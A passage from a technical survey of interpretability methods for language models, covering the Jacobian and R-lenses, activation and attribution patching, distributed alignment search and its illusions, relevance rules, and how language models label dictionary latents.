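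The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a theorem of Charles Stein to the J-lens. If the activations $h$ follow a normal distribution and $f$ is the rest of the network, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. Under these conditions, averaging the causal effects gives exactly the slope that a regression would.

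Real activations are not normally distributed, so regression and the average Jacobian can give different results for steps that work like switches. Suppose a feature $x$ is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and a later layer computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, which is also 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off. Regression gives a slope of 1, so a regression lens includes the later layer's step in full. The Jacobian is 2 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, so the average used by the J-lens is only 0.02. If the feature were on half the time, the average would be 1, and the J-lens would include the whole step too. The J-lens also includes any step that is roughly linear.

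Other positions create a second difference between the regression slope and the Jacobian, even when everything is normally distributed. Suppose the last layer adds a contribution $h$ from this position to a contribution $c$ from another, and $c$ tends to rise by 0.5 when $h$ rises by 1. The Jacobian is 1, the actual effect of $h$, but regression on $h$ alone gives a slope of 1.5 because it includes the accompanying rise in $c$.

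So the J-lens probably contains less of the later computation than the tuned lens does, which is consistent with its success with unspoken intermediates, but its definition doesn't exclude that computation. Yan and colleagues also estimated the errors of the linear approximation in Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and found that they were largest in the earliest layers, where the approximation has to cover the most later layers.

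### Restricting which later effects count

Gurnee and colleagues tested variants of the average Jacobian that leave out some kinds of later effect. In the *frozen-attention* variant, a change to the activation can alter what later layers copy between positions but not which positions they attend to. The *present-only* variant counts effects only at the activation's own position, which makes it more like the logit lens. The *future-only* variant counts effects only at later positions, which isolates what the activation makes available to them.

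The variants performed fairly similarly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Freezing attention sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect. Stopping the calculation one layer before the end slightly improved recovery, perhaps because the last layer is specialised for predicting the next token. Nanda concludes from the same results that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from future positions, since the present-only variant did only slightly better than the logit lens.

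Yan and colleagues found a less clear division in Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, they counted the layer and position combinations where an intermediate concept appeared in the lens's top ten. The ordinary J-lens averaged 18.7. Keeping only effects on the same position lowered the average to 17.1, and removing those effects lowered it to 15.0, so either kind of effect alone gave most of the full count. The best version used the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects and averaged 22.1.

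None of these restrictions excludes the later MLP blocks, which do much of a model's factual recall. The present-only variant removes computation at later positions, but those blocks can still recall a fact from a cue at the same position.

### Replications and reviews

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives a small example from Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "Spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced several of Anthropic's findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over just 25 prompts.

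The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and in 22 of the 23 tested in GPT-2 medium (355 million). Using five times as much text to build the J-lens made almost no difference. Leaving out the first positions of each text greatly improved it, but it was still worse than the logit lens in every layer tested.

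This challenge is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also found the J-lens to be the worst predictor of the next token, and the GPT-2 test didn't look for intermediate concepts. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is a stronger challenge because the lens averages over effects on future positions. But GPT-2 is an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, and the J-lens may need larger models that do more unspoken reasoning. *The Jacobian lens*, an unsigned tutorial, reports that in a 0.8-billion-parameter model the J-lens recovered intermediates better than the logit lens, but both scored close to zero on couplets and evoked concepts.

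The GPT-2 test also shows why next-token prediction is a poor measure of a lens. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the J-lens's entries, the reduced lens beat the logit lens on this measure in 7 of 11 layers. But its top token on all 60 test prompts was one of nine fillers, such as commas and spaces. Like the tuned lens in early layers, it did well by predicting common tokens.

Nanda's review is favourable, but he treats the J-lens as a rough approximation to the model's working memory. He expects it to miss concepts that don't correspond to single tokens and to produce some false positives, and he considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the paper, focus on the comparison with the brain. They praise the averaging for separating concepts the model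 is ready to report from ones that affect the output only in a single context. Averaging removes these incidental effects but keeps associations that hold in most contexts, such as the one between sushi and Japan.

### The R-lens and the sushi example

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of a model. Barez and colleagues report that the lens is most informative between 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or the lens fails to find them.

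In August 2026, a group of researchers proposed the *R-lens* to resolve this. They suspected that errors build up as the calculation of the Jacobian works backwards from the last layer, so they changed three rules in that backward pass:

- They treat the divisor in each normalisation as a constant.
- Many MLP blocks use the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They treat the factor $\sigma(z)$ as a constant, so the slope is simply $\sigma(z)$.
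- Where a block multiplies two signals together, they give half of the credit to each.

The model's own forward pass stays the same. They then average and apply the result just as in the J-lens.

The R-lens gave much more coherent early readouts than the J-lens. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it in layer 14. At "Jordan" in a question about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared in layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below a thousand other words. On prompts like Anthropic's, the R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage tended to grow with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

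The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing the others in nearly every model, and this also held in most cases when they edited only the first half of the layers. They conclude that early layers contain the kind of concepts that the J-lens finds in later layers.

### Whether layer 2 contained Japan

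The following objection to that conclusion is this report's own. At layer 2, the R-lens stands in for nearly the whole network. If later layers usually turn "sushi" into "Japan", their average effect can include that step, and the lens will then show "Japan" for an activation that contains only "sushi".

A linear map can perform such a step. Gurnee and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues, who used Jacobians to build a linear map for the relation "plays the instrument" that produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". A lens averages over all relations, which should weaken each one, but the link between sushi and Japan may survive because it is useful in many contexts. The early R-lens readouts also include "fifth" at the word "fourth", which looks like an association with the current word rather than a step towards an answer.

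A small example shows why ablation doesn't settle the matter. Let an activation have two coordinates, the strength of "sushi" and the strength of "Japan". Suppose the later layers add the two together to decide how strongly to predict "Japan". The lens direction for "Japan" is then $v = (1, 1)$, and these two activations get the same score:

| | Activation | Lens score for "Japan" | After removing $v$ | Model's score for "Japan" afterwards |
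|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cue | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Only the country | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

In both cases, removing the direction destroys the prediction. It has to, because the lens direction summarises how the later layers respond, and removing it leaves them nothing to respond to. The better the lens approximates those layers, the more the ablation disrupts the prediction. The R-lens's larger effect is good evidence that it approximates the later computation well, but it doesn't show whether the activation represented the country or only the cue.

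Swaps have the same problem. With two more coordinates, for "pizza" and "Italy", the activation at "sushi" is (1, 0, 0, 0). Exchanging its "Japan" component for an "Italy" component gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The later layers now score Japan at 0 and Italy at 1, and the model changes its answer as if the original activation had already represented a country.

In the ablation experiment, the researchers instead edited the second-to-last token, which would come after "sushi" in the sushi prompt, and they edited many layers together. At that token, attention may have brought in a country that the model worked out several layers above layer 2. Another weakness is that their main score averages recovery over the layers, so a lens scores higher if it shows a concept too early.

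The R-lens's altered rules might even make it more likely to supply the missing step. Suppose an MLP unit detects sushi and is off in nearly all text, with $z = -2$. The true slope of SiLU there is −0.09, but the R-lens uses $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. Averaged over ordinary text, a sushi signal would then slightly lower the J-lens's score for whatever the unit promotes, but slightly raise the R-lens's score for it. The MLP blocks in most current models multiply SiLU's output by a second signal that can be positive or negative, so the effect may not appear in practice.

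The comparison with probes raises the same doubt. The researchers trained linear probes to tell apart ten concepts in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and looked for the earliest layer at which a probe was at least 99% accurate. They treated this layer as a rough limit on how early a lens could name a concept, but the R-lens named landmarks at an earlier layer. A lens is a linear readout up to its final normalisation, so an ideal probe for the same distinction would do at least as well. The lens could have named landmarks earlier because it supplied an association that the later layers compute, or because 99% accuracy is a much stricter test than a high rank on one prompt. The researchers themselves don't give the limit much weight.

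The activation at layer 2 may still have represented Japan. Models often retrieve facts about a name as soon as they process it, and the first two layers could have begun doing so. An experiment that Gurnee and colleagues added after Dehaene and Naccache's first draft weakly suggests otherwise. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. It jumped to one country or the other only from about 38% of the way through the model. This result, which did not depend on a lens, suggests that early layers mostly carry the input forward. However, the experiment used Claude and tested named countries, not facts about food.

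The same problem affects tools built from lens directions. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) combines J-lens directions for words such as "ambiguous" to map where uncertainty arises in a model's written reasoning. Each reading uses only the text so far, but an early peak could mean either that the model already represents its uncertainty or that it has processed something that tends to make it express uncertainty later.

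### Separating the concept from its cue

The simplest test is to apply the layer 2 lens to the bare embedding of "sushi", before any layer has acted on it. Because layers add to the residual stream, the lens score before normalisation splits exactly into parts. If $e$ is the embedding and $\Delta$ is everything the first two layers added, then

$$v \cdot h_2 = v \cdot e + v \cdot \Delta.$$

If nearly all of the score for "Japan" comes from $e$, the first two layers did almost nothing to produce it. Either the lens supplied the step from sushi to Japan, or the embedding already contained some information about the country. In both cases, it would be wrong to say that the model had computed the country by layer 2.

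If much of the score comes from $\Delta$, the layers did add something relevant, but it might just be a stronger signal for sushi rather than one for Japan. To look for a component that different cues share, researchers could then train a probe for Japan on what the first two layers add at words such as "samurai" and "kimono", and test it on "sushi" and on foods from other countries. Gurnee and colleagues built probes in a similar way for their two-step prompts by averaging activations from prompts that imply the same concept through different cues.

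Researchers can also test this by replacing the outputs of the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 13 at "sushi" with the outputs for a neutral food such as bread. If the country is present by layer 2, it should survive the replacement. If "Japan" disappears from layer 14, those blocks probably supplied it. They might instead have amplified a weak signal that was already there, so it would help to repeat the test with the word "Japan" itself in the prompt and check that the country survives.

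A control concept corrects for a different error, where a lens produces many country names whatever the input. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measures how often the right concept appears among a J-lens's top 100 words and subtracts the rate for an unrelated concept of the same kind. This would not help with the sushi example, because Japan would appear more often than Peru whether the country came from the activation or from the lens.

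The embedding test needs no new training, because Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* provides J-lenses for 36 open models and the R-lens's developers have released theirs. Testing a single word takes one multiplication by an existing matrix, but nobody seems to have published the result.

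## Gradients, patches and subspaces chosen by their effect on the output

Replacing the MLP outputs at "sushi" would be a form of patching, the usual way to test whether a model uses something. Patching results are evidence about use, not content. They are harder to interpret when researchers approximate them with gradients or train a tool to find whatever changes the output most.

### Patching and its gradient approximation

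Patching takes two runs. Researchers alter the base run, using a value from the source run. For an activation $a$ and an output measure $m$, such as the difference between two answers' scores, the effect is

$$m(\text{base run with } a_{\text{source}}) - m(\text{base run}).$$

Suppose the base prompt is "The capital of Italy is" and the source prompt is "The capital of France is". If replacing one activation in the base run with its value from the source run changes the answer from Rome to Paris, the later layers respond to some difference between the two values.

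Testing every activation this way takes one run each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once:

$$(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})^{\top}\, \nabla_a m.$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The gradient combines the slopes of all the later layers, each evaluated at its state in the base run. The same early activation can therefore get a different score if a later layer is in a different state, for instance because the text continued differently.

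The approximation is often good. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared it with real patching on 1,000 dictionary latents in Gemma 2 2B and found a correlation of 0.84, rising above 0.95 for the top 5% of latents. But the approximate scores are hard to compare across layers. The score a latent needed to rank in the top 2% of its layer fell twentyfold from layer 1 to layer 23, so a fixed threshold would exaggerate the importance of early layers.

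### When removing a component changes nothing

Suppose two early components produce $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and a later layer computes $y = \max(a, b)$. Setting either value to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, so a researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both, however, takes $y$ to 0. If both values start at 0 instead, restoring either one by patching raises $y$ to 1, so each component appears to matter.

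Attribution patching can also overestimate the effect of removing $a$ in this example. If $b$ is 0.9, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 1, so the estimated effect is −1, but the true effect is −0.1. If $b$ is 1.1, the estimate and the true effect are both 0. Since $a$ is 1 in both cases, its score changes only because of $b$ and the way a later layer combines the two.

Attention often has flat regions like this. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and its weight on the first is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. At $s = 6$ the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. A patch that lowers $s$ by 12 reduces the weight to 0.002, so the head switches almost entirely to the other token. The weight changes by −0.995, but attribution patching would use the gradient at $s = 6$ and estimate a change of only −0.03.

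*Self-repair* can also hide a component's contribution. In the max example, both components were active from the start. In self-repair, a later component becomes active only when an earlier one is missing. A simple case is

$$y = a + \max(0,\, 1 - a).$$

With $a = 1$, the second term is 0 and $y$ is 1. Removing $a$ raises the second term to 1, so $y$ doesn't change. Holding the second term at its original value of 0 would show that $a$ supplied the whole output.

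*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a demonstration by McGrath and colleagues that such backup behaviour makes patching miss components in large language models. It also cites the "backup" attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which act much like the heads that normally copy a name into the answer. A null result from patching is therefore weak evidence that a component did nothing, although it does correctly predict the effect of removing that component alone.

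### Corrections to the gradient

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to shortlist components, then check each one by actually patching it. The check catches components whose scores are too high, so their main concern is components the shortlist misses. Their improved version, AtP\*, makes two changes.

The first correction addresses saturated attention. For the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example above, it would use the true change in the weight, −0.995. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

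The second, *GradDrop*, addresses effects that nearly cancel. Suppose that, in a 12-layer model, a component's direct effect on the output is 1 and its effect through one later layer is −0.9. The total is 0.1, but if the gradient estimates the second effect as −1, the estimated total is 0. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In this example, blocking the later layer gives 1 and every other pass gives 0, so the score is 1/11, or about 0.09.

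GradDrop would also give a positive score if the later layer compensated completely, even though removing the component would then have no effect. This is useful for finding contributions that self-repair hides, but the score doesn't always estimate the effect of a patch.

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching outperformed the other approximations they tried and that their corrections improved it further. *Integrated gradients* instead averages the gradient at many points between the base value and the source value. For a single activation, multiplying this average by the change in the activation gives an estimate that approaches the true patching effect as the number of points grows. In the attention example, the estimate is −0.995. *Relevance patching* changes the backward pass, using rules like those of the R-lens, which treat some of the network's nonlinear factors as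 constants. This can avoid misleading local slopes, but the result isn't guaranteed to match that of a real patch.

Better approximations don't help with the max example, because the true effect of removing either component alone is zero. To learn more, researchers have to remove both components or hold the later layers fixed.

### A direction the model never uses

Patching a whole activation replaces everything it carries. To isolate one concept, researchers often patch only a direction. For a unit vector $v$, the patched activation is

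$$h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - v^{\top}h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v.$$

The best-known way to choose $v$ is *distributed alignment search* (DAS). Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, pick one of the algorithm's variables, and train $v$ so that patching along $v$ changes the output as if that variable had changed. Fitting-time leakage is possible because this training makes $v$ depend on how later layers respond to the patch.

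Makelov and colleagues show the danger with a network of three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = h_3 + 2h_2.$$

The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. It never reads $h_1$, and $h_2$ never varies. Now patch from $x = -1$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (−1, 0, −1), so their projections on $v$ differ by $-\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds (−1, −1, 0):

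$$(1, 0, 1) + (-1, -1, 0) = (0, -1, 1), \qquad y = 1 + 2(-1) = -1.$$

The output changes from 1 to −1, as it would if the input had changed, although $h_3$ still holds the old input. The patch transfers a difference in $h_1$, which the output ignores, into a change in $h_2$, which the input never affects. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely gives (−1, 0, 1) and leaves $y$ at 1.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small. They used sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something over, so that the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the two names to decide which one to copy, and that the MLP block at layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that block's hidden units and another in the residual stream after it, each to make the model behave as if the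 order had changed. They then measured how far patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. At a reduction of 100%, the model favors neither name on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the block's output can reflect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
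| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the MLP direction had a large effect, although patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. Most of the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, and many directions can have a component in them. They found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the block random weights, although the model could not have learned to use that direction.

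Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction sound. It keeps most of its effect after a similar test and closely resembles the direction that most shifts the attention of the name-copying heads. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, they also trained directions that changed which facts the model recalled, for example putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. As before, patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

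### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such directions as facts about the geometry of a network's representations. They applied the test for illusions to $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. After they removed the part that the output weights map to zero, patching along what remained kept only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone agrees is right.

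This objection depends on the length of the direction used for patching. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so whichever direction we start from, the part that affects the output points along (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues patched with this part at its reduced length, where $h_3$ keeps 20% of its effect and the misleading direction keeps 40%. If we rescale this part to unit length, as the patching formula requires, both keep 100%. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network at either length, so the example provides little evidence about how the test performs in GPT-2.

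Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the small network. Rotating its three hidden coordinates can make the misleading direction play the role of $h_3$, so the distinction between the two depends on the choice of coordinates. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, which is a separate part of the model.

Wu and colleagues also found in their replication that the MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers, while a residual-stream direction changed 70%. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a model can combine several components, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. The comparison with the whole MLP activation is more informative, because it shows that the direction produces an effect the MLP doesn't normally have.

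Wu and colleagues' reply is strongest on the factual-recall experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may just make the model return the source answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other fact. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, where the test used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from training.

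### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

The trained residual-stream direction also had more effect than the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the change in an activation from base to source, and $w$ the gradient of the output measure. For small changes, patching along a unit vector $d$ has the effect

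$$e(d) = (w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\Delta).$$

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to $w^{\top}\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. The largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^{\top}\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big),$$

which a direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ achieves.

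If the measure in the small network is $-y$, a positive effect moves the output towards the source. Within the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the change is $\Delta = (-2, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (0, -2)$. The whole plane has an effect of 0, but the direction in it with the largest effect, which is the misleading one, has an effect of 2. With all three units available, the largest effect of any direction is 4.16, more than twice the effect of changing the input itself. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour that direction over $h_3$.

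Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models. They first patched the last layer's activation at the last position. Only the final readout follows, so patching the whole activation there has exactly the same effect as changing the whole prompt. DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than that in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, with a median of 1.6 to 3 times the prompt's effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the prompt's effect, from the same starting directions, it came within a median of 3% of that effect. This is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the training objective.

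In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At 4,300 of them, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the text. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the prompt, but a map based on DAS would still make the model seem to use information in places where it doesn't.

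In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review containing the verb "cherished". Patching the whole activation at that verb in layer 10 produced about 10% of the effect of changing the prompt, while patching only a direction trained with DAS produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 9%. Patching the trained direction made the last position attend more to the verb, which patching the whole activation hardly did. Layer 10's apparent importance therefore came mostly from this change in later attention.

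A part might have more effect than the whole because of a confounding feature, such as a second difference between the prompts that cancels the first. To check, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated six grammatical tasks with prompt pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The part still had more effect than the whole in all 84 combinations of model and task.

Whole-activation patching is an imperfect reference. In Pythia-410M, patching only the adjective and verb positions had about 120% of the effect of changing the prompt, because the altered run mixed two inputs in a way that no real prompt does. But nobody trains this kind of patch to have a large effect, so it avoids the bias that DAS introduces.

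### Maps that do the computation themselves

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed the tight restrictions that come with using a single direction. They allowed any invertible map from activations to new coordinates, patched some of those coordinates and mapped the result back. They measured success by *interchange accuracy*, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer a proposed algorithm predicts.

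They prove that some map gives perfect accuracy for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activation at every layer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

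The second and third assumptions make it possible for a flexible enough map to act as a lookup table. Because an activation identifies the whole input, the map can supply, for each patch, an activation from which the later layers produce the answer the algorithm calls for. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on the name task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm first determines which order the names follow, then chooses the answer. The non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. On a task that compares two pairs of inputs, the maps reached more than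 80% accuracy with a small random network.

The flexible, non-linear maps also removed evidence about where the results of the comparisons were located. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps were much worse at finding these results at the third layer than at earlier layers, while non-linear maps found them almost perfectly at every layer.

These results don't discredit every alignment. The maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that hadn't appeared in training, which suggests the maps had learned particular names rather than a general procedure. Linear maps also followed the model's real progress more closely. But even linear maps sometimes gave higher accuracy than the model itself, so restricting the map reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

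### Explanations that barely depend on later layers

Some methods have the opposite fault. In image recognition, researchers often explain a prediction by distributing its score backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share called its relevance. Many methods replace the gradient with rules that look more sensible for a single layer. One common rule passes relevance only through positive contributions:

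$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{[w_{ij}h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik}h_k]^+}\, R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in the later layer, $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the earlier one, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, and $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative values with zero.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) shows that this rule gradually loses information about where the relevance started. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector to nearly the same direction. Suppose each layer has two units and passes 60% of a unit's relevance to its counterpart below and 40% to the other. After five layers, relevance that started entirely at "cat" becomes (0.5002, 0.4998) and relevance that started entirely at "dog" becomes (0.4998, 0.5002), so the two explanations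 are practically the same.

They found this in two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Under the positive-only rule, the explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture were almost identical. Another method, guided backpropagation, gave the same explanation after they randomised the last layer, which determines the network's answer. Ordinary gradients avoid the problem, but of the modified rules they tested, only DeepLIFT did, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

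These methods are meant to explain why the network chose an answer, but they can't, because their results would be the same for another answer. At best they show which parts of the input are prominent in the early layers, so being free of leakage from later computation doesn't make them safe. Whether relevance patching has this fault depends on its rules, and randomising the later layers is an easy way to check.

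Grad-CAM, another popular image method, loses only some of the information about later computation. It takes maps of where features occur in the image and gives each map a single weight, based on its average gradient. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network whose later layers had no connection to the bottom 24% of the image. The network still had the right class among its top five predictions 87% of the time. Grad-CAM highlighted objects in the part the network couldn't use, because a feature that mattered in the upper part received the same weight everywhere.

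### What each measurement supports

| Measurement | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a whole activation | Later layers respond to a difference between the two runs at this point | Which information they respond to, and whether a null result hides a backup |
| Attribution patching | The output is sensitive to small changes here, so a real patch is worthwhile | The effect of replacing the activation completely |
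| Patching a direction trained for its effect | Editing along this direction controls the output | Whether the model normally uses it |
| Unrestricted alignment map | The activation distinguishes the inputs | Whether the network follows the proposed algorithm |
| Positive-only relevance rule | These parts of the input activate early layers | Why the network chose this answer over another |

None of these measurements shows by itself that a network has finished computing something by a given layer. If two prompts have the same length, patching the activations from one into the other at every position of any single layer has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. This is true even at layer 1, so a full effect there shows only that the layer carries the information in the prompt.

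## Explanations written with later text in view

Later words can leak into an explanation just as later layers can, usually through labelling. In "The old man the boat", "man" turns out to be a verb, and someone who has read the whole sentence might label the activation at "man" as a verb. But the model had probably represented it as a noun when it processed that word, which is how most readers first interpret it.

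### How latents get their labels

A large feature dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline in which a language model labels them for about $200 per million. They ran dictionaries over ten million tokens of text and, for each one of the latents, gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 excerpts in which the latent was active. Each excerpt is 32 tokens long, and the active token can be anywhere in it. If every position is equally likely, each excerpt gives the labelling model an average of 15.5 tokens that come after the active one.

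Explanations are normally written with later text in view. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gave its labelling model five tokens on either side of the active one. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes labelling models that are usually given text from before and after the activation, along with the tokens that the latent makes more or less likely.

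Researchers choose these excerpts by the latent's activation, which can't depend on what follows, so the later text in them isn't biased. A label such as "comes before an apology" may therefore be true of the texts as a whole, but it becomes a problem when someone uses it to describe a single run. Suppose a latent is active at the end of questions about where someone was last night. In crime novels, most replies to such questions are lies, so a labelling model that sees them writes "about to lie". An auditor later finds the latent active just before a chatbot answers such a question and concludes that it was planning to lie. But the latent would be just as active before an honest answer. A labeller shown only the text up to the active token would have written "question about someone's whereabouts".

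The usual scoring methods don't catch this. In the method Paulo and colleagues call detection, a second model uses the label to predict which excerpts activate the latent. That model is also given the later text, so "about to lie" would get a good score.

A label such as "predicts X" also runs together two claims: that X tends to follow when the latent is active, and that the latent makes the model more likely to write X. The second needs an experiment. Paulo and colleagues have the model write text with and without a change to the latent, and measure how much more probable the label $z$ becomes to a scoring model that reads the result:

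$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\big].$$

They compare only changes of equal strength, since a strong enough change makes the model repeat the same words, which are easy to describe. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. "Promotes words about reputation" is a good label, as long as readers take it to describe the latent's effect.

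### What earlier text predicts and what is new

Labellers who look ahead may also be looking in the wrong direction, since much of what an activation contains comes from well before the current token. In *Priors in Time*, projecting an activation onto the activations of the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of its variance. Ordinary dictionaries ignore this. Their training objective is equivalent to assuming that the latents $z_t$ at different positions are independent,

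$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)},$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. It also assumes that each position needs about the same number of latents, although the activations grow more complex as the text goes on.

*Priors in Time* proposes an alternative that splits each activation into two parts. A learned attention step over earlier activations gives the predictable part, and a sparse dictionary describes the rest, which is new at this token. Neither part uses later text. A labeller would need the earlier text to describe the first part and the latest words to describe the second. The predictable part also captured the correct parse of misleading sentences like the "old man" example. The correct reading can appear only once the model has reached the words that resolve the ambiguity, so assigning that reading to "man" would still be a mistake.

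### Natural language autoencoders

Most dictionaries label a latent once and reuse the label everywhere. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) writes a new description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from that text alone. Training minimises

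$$\mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)} \,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

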